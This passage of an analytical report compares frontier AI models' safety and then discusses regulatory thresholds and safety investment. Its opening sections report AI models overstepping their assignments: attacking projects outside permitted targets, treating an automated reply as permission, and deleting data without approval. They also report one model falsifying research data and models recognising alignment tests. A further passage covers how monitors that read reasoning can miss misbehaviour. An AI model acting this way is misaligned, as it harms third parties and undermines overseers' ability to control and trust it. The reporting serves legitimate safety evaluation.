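Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 seems safer because it never developed an attack. GPT-5.5 sometimes did, and mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail. A more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

Järviniemi and colleagues also can't tell how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 comes from better behaviour and how much from the model recognising the test. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included the thought that it might be in an alignment test, whereas the newer Claude models suspected such a test much more often.

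The researchers also replayed the July incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They gave each of seven models a summary of the work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue in a simulation. When asked directly, all seven said that attacking would do real harm, but all except Opus 5.5 frequently attacked. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5, which almost never attacked in the 100 scenarios, often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun. A low rate of starting attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will stop one already under way.

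### Is Astra safer than Sol?

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. Later that month, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which found that Astra was more likely than Sol to commit one kind of violation. The workplace results below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the exact attack rates come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

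| | OpenAI's workplace test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Computer and browser work, such as email and sales | Difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts have failed |
| What counts as a failure | Unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak | An attempt to deliver malicious code to a project outside the permitted targets |
| Protection | Results with and without instructions on when to ask the user | Filters against harmful cyber activity switched off |
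| Sol's failure rate | 18.8% without the instructions, 8.0% with them | 6.3% |
| Astra's failure rate | 3.4% without the instructions, 3.0% with them | 29.2% |

In the workplace test, OpenAI used ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but every task had a safe solution. Without the confirmation instructions, Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. With them, as users have by default, it was three eighths of Sol's. The instructions helped Sol much more because it had more room to improve. They also reversed the order of two older models, Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna did slightly worse than Sol without the instructions and slightly better with them.

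Astra's advantage over Sol also varies by type of harm. With the instructions, the rate of unauthorised external messages was 8.4% for Sol and 1.4% for Astra, but the gap was smaller for unauthorised transactions, at 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

Another OpenAI test contradicts the conclusion that Astra is safer at office work and more dangerous at hacking. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. AISI's test ranked the models in the opposite order, although both tests measured whether a model breaks out of its assignment when a hacking task is too hard, and both were run without cyber safeguards.

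One possible reason is that Astra learned to leave alone the sort of target used in OpenAI's test, but not strangers' software. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked infrastructure outside their task in the Hugging Face incident. It didn't build training exercises to match the test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions across other tasks.

Another possible reason is that Astra often suspected the AISI scenarios weren't real. Other language models generated the responses to its actions, and in Järviniemi and colleagues' later runs Astra stated in 89% of cases that these responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. But Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, which is much more worrying than attacking only targets it knew to be fake. Some of the flaws it claimed to have found in the simulation also didn't exist.

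The wording of the task also mattered greatly. AISI's standard instructions listed the permitted networks without mentioning the internet. With these instructions, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs of the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave in early testing. When Souly and colleagues added that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Users can therefore considerably reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by adding one sentence.

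In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol never asked. An automated reply told Astra to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. OpenAI's confirmation instructions require asking, which is probably useful when a person answers but provides little protection when an agent runs unattended and receives an automated reply.

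OpenAI also tested both models in conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. With this many failures, the 53% reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI found harder to monitor in Astra, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's.

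"Astra is safer" could therefore mean several things. The claim has good support for routine work with a user present. For unattended agents working on hard security tasks without filters, AISI's results contradict it, though the forbidden-target test supports it. Whether Astra poses less total risk depends on how often each situation arises and how bad the failures are.

With the default instructions, Astra causes 5 fewer failures than Sol per 100 tasks like OpenAI's workplace tasks. But it attempts about 23 more attacks per 100 situations like AISI's. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a workplace failure, Astra is safer overall only if there are more than about 4,600 workplace tasks for every situation like AISI's. Both tests used unusually difficult cases, so these figures don't establish which model is safer in practice, but they show that worse behavior in a rare situation can outweigh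 a large improvement in common ones.

AISI later tested Astra and Sol on a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra gained control of the target in every completed run, while Sol always failed. Although the network had no human defenders, Astra's attacks are clearly more likely to succeed than Sol's. However, OpenAI surrounds Astra with stronger safeguards, including a monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools. Astra as released could therefore be safer than Sol even if the underlying model is more dangerous.

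### Which rankings hold?

Rankings are most stable for simple harmful requests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on both Stanford benchmarks, and R1 and Grok 4 ranked below all four. These are 2025 models, so the ranking may not apply to their successors.

Astra's advantage over Sol in resisting prompt injection also holds across testers. OpenAI found a large improvement in its own tests, and in Gray Swan's external test the attack success rate across fifteen attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Rankings of how well the two models stay within their assignments are much less stable. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of one simulated research task and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo also found that Astra often recognised tests, and it doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence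 that the model is aligned.

Mythos 5 did worst in both the July incident and AISI's 100 scenarios. The two results are not independent, because AISI modelled the scenarios partly on what Mythos 5 had done. A test based on another model's worst failure might produce a different ranking.

None of these results supports a general ranking of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's models cheated less often in AISI's earlier challenges, but in the 100 scenarios one Anthropic model had the highest rate of attempted attacks and another tied for the lowest.

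## Do company policies and laws ask for "safe" or for "safer than"?

The main rules for frontier AI require developers to show that a model is safe enough, but mostly let each developer decide what "enough" means. They allow exceptions based on comparisons with other models. A developer may skip some checks if a model is no riskier than an earlier one, or relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards. None of the AI rules described below requires a guarantee of safety or sets a maximum probability of disaster.

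The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with those duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy on severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in the EU and California.

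| Rule | Operative words | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, on whether to proceed with a model | Its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable" | Threshold |
| EU Code, on lighter checks | "similarly safe or safer model" | Comparative |
| EU Code, on protection against theft | Capabilities "inferior to" those of a downloadable model | Comparative, but about capability |
| Preparedness Framework, on release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Threshold |
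| Preparedness Framework, on rivals' releases | Safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" | Comparative |
| Frontier Governance Framework, on release | Residual risk "within acceptable levels" | Threshold |

The EU Code mentions guarantees only in a list of example safety measures, which includes "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Developers don't have to use these techniques.

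### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code lets developers compare models on one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a model can qualify for lighter checks on one risk but not on another. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the rules, gives the full conditions. The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which is either one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or one that has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no other good reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

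The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, inclinations or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

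A model that qualifies gets much less outside scrutiny. Its developer doesn't need independent experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). After release, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. The developer still has to explain to the EU's AI Office why the comparison is justified.

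*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models at once: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, and gives the other two similar protections, it has little left to do for them. This seems sensible, since repeating every test on a weaker model would take evaluators' time and probably reveal little.

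The comparison usually depends on an absolute judgment, because the developer has already found the reference model's risk acceptable. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without such an assessment.

Another weakness is that the required tests measure capability, and models of similar capability can behave very differently, as Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's simulations. The third condition covers such differences only if the developer knows about them, which is less likely if no outsider tests the model.

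The Code seems to prevent long chains of comparisons. A model that has undergone only part of the full assessment presumably can't become the reference for the next model. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The EU's rule on theft contains a looser comparison. Developers must protect a model against thieves unless it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little that isn't already free. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. As downloadable models improve, a model that must be protected this year may be exempt in two years, even though a thief could do just as much damage with it.

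### When a rival releases first

OpenAI used to have a policy against releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Since April 2025, it has been able to release a model with "High" capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs such safeguards during development too.

OpenAI may lower these requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents this as a response to changes across the industry. OpenAI first has to confirm rigorously that the other company has done so. It then has to meet three conditions:

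- It judges that lowering the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up this claim.

Fortune summarised OpenAI's policy change as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. That summary omits the conditions, which are fairly strict as written. But the requirement that OpenAI's safeguards be more protective than the rival's is weak on its own, because if the rival's safeguards stop 20% of attacks, safeguards that stop 25% would meet it. The condition on overall risk is stronger, although OpenAI would judge any increase against a world where the rival's model already exists.

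Two companies with this clause can't lead each other to weaken their safeguards, since neither can lower its own to the other's level. But both can lower their safeguards most of the way to a careless third company's level, so the least careful developer has the most influence on the baseline.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". So the threshold can depend partly on a comparison, even if OpenAI never uses the special clause.

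Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity, still linked to the 2025 version.

Anthropic's decision about whether to pause development now depends partly on its competitors. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The same dangerous model could therefore lead to a pause if Anthropic were a year ahead,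 but not if it were a week ahead. Reviewers have criticised several frontier developers for weakening such pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Limits without numbers

A developer that signs the EU Code promises to proceed with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable, but it sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It has to define measurable levels of capability for each major risk, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable. It also has to leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. It may estimate the risk as a probability and an amount of damage, or simply use a word such as "moderate". Two developers could therefore comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

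OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. These figures set a minimum severity but no maximum probability. A model with a 5% yearly chance of contributing to such an incident and one with a 0.01% chance involve the same severity. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but doesn't say whether 0.01% would be acceptable.

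In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further frontier training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. This is also a threshold rule, and it is more demanding than a fixed list of tests because someone has to argue that the protections are enough. But without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

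Other industries use numerical safety targets. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a less than one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. If a fleet of aircraft flew 50 million hours a year, a system that just met this target would fail about once every 20 years. A chatbot that caused a disaster in one of every billion conversations would cause about one a day if people had a billion conversations with it daily. A numerical limit for AI would therefore have to cover total use over a stated period.

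*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers set explicit limits on the probability and severity of harm. It recommends using these limits mainly to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without more safeguards, because it considers current risk estimates too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. Neither the EU Code nor OpenAI's two frameworks set a numerical limit on probability, and Anthropic has recently rated overall risk in words such as "low".

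A numerical limit would show how much risk a developer is willing to accept. Opponents of such limits can reasonably argue that a precise one is of little use if risk estimates might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But if one company considered a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe acceptable and another set its limit at 0.001%, the public would still have good reason to know.

### The argument for marginal risk

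Supporters of comparative rules argue that withholding a system does little good if equally dangerous ones are already available. Suppose criminals can download a model that writes malware. If another company refuses to release an equally capable model, the criminals will use the one they have, while honest customers lose the new model's benefits. A regulator who looked only at the new model's absolute risk would blame it for crimes that would have happened anyway. The regulator can avoid this mistake by measuring marginal risk, which is only the risk the new model adds.

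The argument depends on whether the systems are substitutes. A new model may be cheaper, easier to use or less likely to refuse, and so attract criminals who didn't use the old one. Even an exact copy adds some risk if the first company can ban abusive users and the second can't.

The argument is also much weaker for accidents and loss of control than for misuse. A criminal needs only one capable model, but every additional model that might escape its developer's control adds to the risk of an escape. For example, if five models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping per year, the chance that at least one escapes is 4.9%. A sixth such model raises this to 5.9%. Withholding the sixth would therefore reduce the risk by about 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1 point if the other five didn't exist.

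Even for misuse, the marginal-risk argument can justify a situation that nobody would choose. If six companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. But if all six withdrew, criminals would have none of the models. No single company can bring this about, but a government may be able to. Marginal risk is therefore a better reason for a company to release a model than for a regulator to leave the whole industry alone.

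### How the baseline slides

Critics object that the baseline for marginal risk gets worse over time. Suppose a rule allows each new system to be up to 10% riskier than the last. Even if every developer follows the rule, the risk can reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten systems (1.1¹⁰) and almost eleven times after 25.

A rule that allows no increase could have the same result in practice. Evaluators could easily miss a series of small increases, because detecting a 10% difference can take more than 100,000 trials per system.

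The baseline may also be poor. Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators often compare AI systems with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. They think arguing that a system is "no worse than baseline" weakens a safety case, because the conclusion then rests on statistical inference instead of deduction. MARIA, the framework for comparing systems when there is no right answer, has this problem too.

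### Railways and medical devices

Some European railways have long used a comparative rule without an obvious decline in safety standards. The European standard EN 50126 describes a French principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Engineers may accept more risk from one hazard if they reduce the risk from another by at least as much.

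Under EU Regulation 402/2013, a railway company can justify a significant change by comparing it with a similar system. That system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions. A company therefore can't justify a new system by comparing it with an old one that no longer meets modern standards.

*Fatal train accidents on Europe's railways* (Evans, 2011) estimated that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by about 6% per year between 1990 and 2009. The comparative rule can't account for all of this decline, because signalling and trains also improved and countries used different safety rules. But the decline shows that risk can fall steadily under a comparative rule. Railways also have an advantage over AI developers, because a train design can stay in service for decades, long enough for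 engineers to learn how safe it is.

US medical devices are a more worrying precedent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of the devices it reviews through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. That older device may itself have been cleared this way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to devices sold before the law changed in 1976, many of which never had a full safety review. The US Supreme Court said in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety".

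Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*. The implant descended from dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades, including some that surgeons had already abandoned because they failed too often. Its maker recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery.

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause death or serious harm. The FDA had cleared 80 of these devices (71%) through 510(k) and approved 21 (19%) through its stricter process, which normally requires clinical evidence. But far more devices go through 510(k), often thousands a year compared with dozens, so the recall figures alone don't show that a device cleared by comparison is more likely to be dangerous than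 one with full approval.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence of a slide, because they compared devices within the 510(k) process. They found that a device was about six times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind if one of its predicates had had one. Some of this difference may reflect the type of device, since a heart pump is riskier than a thermometer. But we would also expect this pattern if faults pass from predicates to the devices based on them, and a voluntary recall doesn't stop a device from serving as a predicate.

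These precedents suggest that the slide depends on what can serve as a reference. The EU Code, like the medical rule, accepts old models that never had a full assessment. But as under the railway rule, a reference model can lose its status, and developers then can no longer rely on it indefinitely.

### Fixed references and absolute limits

One way to stop the slide is to keep the same reference system, as OpenAI does for chemical and biological weapons in its Frontier Governance Framework. A model reaches the second of three risk levels if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Later models don't change this baseline. By contrast, OpenAI's lowest risk level for cyberattacks includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and those resources grow every year.

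If the reference stays fixed at the tools of 2021, a model in 2030 may still count as a serious increase in risk even if it adds nothing to what anyone can already download. Developers would then have to restrict it without making the world much safer. Someone deciding whether to release a model would want both a fixed reference, to measure how far total risk has risen, and a current one, to predict what withholding the model would achieve.

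Another reply is to combine the comparison with an absolute limit, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive does in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Bloomfield and Rushby cite this document as an example of how a regulator decides what is tolerable. The document suggests that workers should normally face a yearly risk of death no higher than 1 in 1,000, and that the limit should be 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below these limits, companies still have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which involves comparing the available measures.

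The table shows how the two replies work if the first system has a yearly risk of 0.05% and developers use all the freedom the rule gives them.

| System | Up to 10% riskier than the last one | Up to 10% riskier than the first one | Up to 10% riskier than the last one, with a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 0.055% | 0.055% | 0.055% |
| Fifth | 0.081% | 0.055% | 0.081% |
| Eighth | 0.107% | 0.055% | 0.1% |
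| Tenth | 0.130% | 0.055% | 0.1% |
| Twentieth | 0.336% | 0.055% | 0.1% |

Limiting the risk from each system doesn't limit the total risk. If ten companies each run a system with an independent 0.1% yearly risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% per year. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks can become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale, so regulators would also need to consider how many systems are in use.

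The right limit on risk may also be far below the existing system's risk. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that deaths caused by self-driving cars are a hundred times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. By that standard, a self-driving car with two thirds fewer crashes than human drivers would be much safer than they are but still not nearly safe enough.

The EU Code already combines a comparison with an absolute requirement, since a model can be compared with a reference model, but the reference model's own risk must normally be acceptable. But developers set the criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could loosen them instead of making its model safer. It would have to justify the change to the AI Office, which would have no official numerical limit to hold it to.

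## How much does each developer invest in safety, and can it be checked?

Safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to making its systems safer, and the delays it accepts to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a few figures on their own investment, but these measure different things, and outsiders mostly can't check them. The public evidence isn't good enough to rank developers by how much they invest. The most informative evidence is about the time and sales they have given up for safety.

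### Computing power

One possible measure is the share of a company's computing power, or "compute", that goes to safety, since AI researchers run most of their experiments on specialised chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes an estimate of this share for the week of 13–20 July. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work, including alignment, tests of models, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally. Of the R&D compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety projects.

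Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. Anthropic also calls compute an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips.

OpenAI has instead published a figure for monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that a new system for monitoring the company's riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI announced the system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

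Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer review. The 20% figure is the compute that monitoring adds to the activity being monitored, and Xataka warns against reading it as a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. The increase varies a lot with the type of activity.

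The percentages therefore have different denominators:

| Figure | What the company counts | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Safety research | All compute for AI R&D |
| Anthropic's 12% | Safety research | R&D compute that AI agents direct |
| OpenAI's 20% | Monitoring of its own models | The compute for the activities it monitors |

Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute for R&D and 40 for serving customers. It spends 3.6 of the R&D units on safety research. It also monitors activities that use 30 units, and monitoring adds 20% to that, or 6 units, which brings the company's total to 106. The company can truthfully report that 6% of its R&D compute goes to safety research and that monitoring adds 20%. It can also report that safety research takes 3.4% of all its compute, or that research and monitoring together take 9.1%. Because one company can report both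 6% and 20%, OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% don't show which of them invests more in safety.

Anthropic also monitors its agents and checks their actions before they are carried out, but it isn't clear whether the 6% includes any of this. OpenAI's total spending on monitoring can grow even if the overhead stays at 20%, because the company has extended the system to more activities. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal use with tools.

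Journalists sometimes misstate what a percentage is a share of. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. But Anthropic's percentages exclude the compute used to serve customers, and they cover research more than monitoring.

An announcement that a company is shifting compute to safety is even harder to interpret. If a developer says it is moving 5% of its compute to safety, the share it uses for safety could be rising from 1% to 6% or from 20% to 25%.

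Anthropic's estimate also covers only one week. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and other R&D normally uses 94. If the company starts a training run that uses another 100 units a week, the safety share falls from 6% to 3%. If it pauses half of its other R&D instead, the share rises to about 11%. The safety researchers do the same amount of work in each case, so a pause in training can look like an increase in safety research.

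Developers that devote equal shares of their compute to safety can also differ widely in the amount they devote. A company with three times as much compute as its rival puts more into safety at 6% than the rival does at 12%. The amount is a better guide than the share to how much research gets done, though the share better reflects the company's priorities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Outsiders can therefore roughly compare developers' total compute, but not what they use it for.

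### Staff

Counting people captures research that needs few chips. In March 2026, Olson suggested in the Bloomberg Opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. She called this a rough estimate, and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error next to the money spent on making AI more powerful.

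The imbalance is probably real, but comparing spending on safety roles with all spending on capabilities partly compares salaries with the price of chips. Suppose a company employs 200 researchers at $1 million each per year, half of them on safety, and spends $10 billion a year on compute to make its models more powerful. It could accurately say that half of its researchers work on safety, although safety salaries are about 1% of its combined spending on researchers and compute.

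Headcounts also depend on who counts as safety staff. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in November 2025 that about 60 research teams at Anthropic were identifying threats, building safeguards and studying AI's effects on the economy. Economic research doesn't make a model less likely to cause an accident. The figure also counts teams rather than people, so the total could be 150 people or 600.

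Job advertisements are public and easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how much a developer invests in safety. An advertisement only shows that a company wants to hire somebody, and a single one may fill several positions. Job titles are also unreliable, since one company's "safety engineer" may do the same work as another's "security engineer".

Transfers of existing staff are more informative because they show which work a company is willing to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to teams for security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams paused work on new features. The transfers began in April, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.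 Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior team leaders.

The sum of these numbers, almost 300, is not a reliable count of the safety staff Anthropic has added. The product engineers could return to their old jobs once their teams met certain security criteria, and some people may have moved twice. Reliability and privacy also include a lot of work that any software company has to do.

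The later transfers are better evidence of a change in priorities. Most of the first few dozen people came from the teams for pretraining (a model's initial training), reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models). Many of them would otherwise have been making Claude more capable or cheaper to run. Experts in these fields are hard to replace, so moving them is probably a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than hiring the same number of junior safety researchers.

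### Publications

Published research is easier to count than staff. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Google's Gemini language model read only the titles and estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded each safety probability to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company, with a 90% confidence interval, to estimate how the share of safety publications had changed over time.

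The share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. Finke concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, as Finke acknowledged in a reposted version of the study, so the results don't support a firm ranking.

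The intervals are wide partly because there are few publications. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six per year. If three out of six posts are about safety, a 90% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 15% to 85%. Finke's method narrows the interval by using data from neighbouring years, which works only if the share changes gradually.

Rounding the probabilities can distort the result too. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, we would expect about four of them to be, but Finke's method would count none.

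A bigger problem is that companies choose what to publish. Readers of the reposted version pointed out that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which inflates the safety share for all three. DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers its share. Finke's count missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog, so Anthropic's share is probably too low as well.

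Suppose a company finishes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year. If it publishes all the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects, safety makes up 50% of its publications but only 10% of its research. If it later publishes 40 capability projects a year, safety falls to 20% of its publications, although its research hasn't changed. Finke suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as the people behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

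Publication counts therefore can't show how much effort a company puts into safety. They might show how much safety research it shares, which is useful in itself, but only if the count covers every place the company publishes.

### Money

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, after selling $81 billion of shares, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. US rules require listed companies to report how much they spend on R&D, but not how much of that goes to safety. A company that published a safety figure would still have to decide what to count, for example the salary of an engineer who makes a coding agent both more reliable and more useful.

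Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) instead assesses the company's progress toward goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. It includes commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board. Progress toward these goals matters more than the money spent on them, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic invests in safety, and the company is assessing itself.

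Accounts would also leave out the part of safety's cost that comes from lost revenue. In a reply to a critic, reprinted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei says that the company's filters against biological weapons block many harmless requests from biologists, and that competitors use this to win customers. The lost sales could easily exceed the engineers' salaries, but outsiders can't tell how many customers leave because of the filters.

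### Delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors for the sake of its mission. The essay came out on 30 November with news of another such decision, to delay the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic mainly needed time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January.

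Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help build the next one. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* adds that the company has postponed the general release of some advanced models.

Delay can be stronger evidence of caution than a stated budget. An action is informative if a careful company is much more likely to take it than a careless one. Suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would announce a large safety budget, the announcement raises the probability that this company is careful from 50% to only 53%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53. If 50% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones would accept a long delay, the delay raises it to 83%, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

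A careless company can easily claim a large safety budget by defining safety broadly. A delay is harder to fake and usually sets a company back more. Amodei points out that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

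But outsiders can't check that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November. Large projects often slip because of late chips or software problems, and a company could present such a slip as caution. Smaller research projects are also continuing during the delay, so Anthropic isn't losing six full weeks of progress.

The delay may also have benefited the company commercially. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If investors reward companies for announcing delays, careless companies have a reason to announce them too. One day's share price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, but the rise makes it harder to argue that the delay was obviously a sacrifice.

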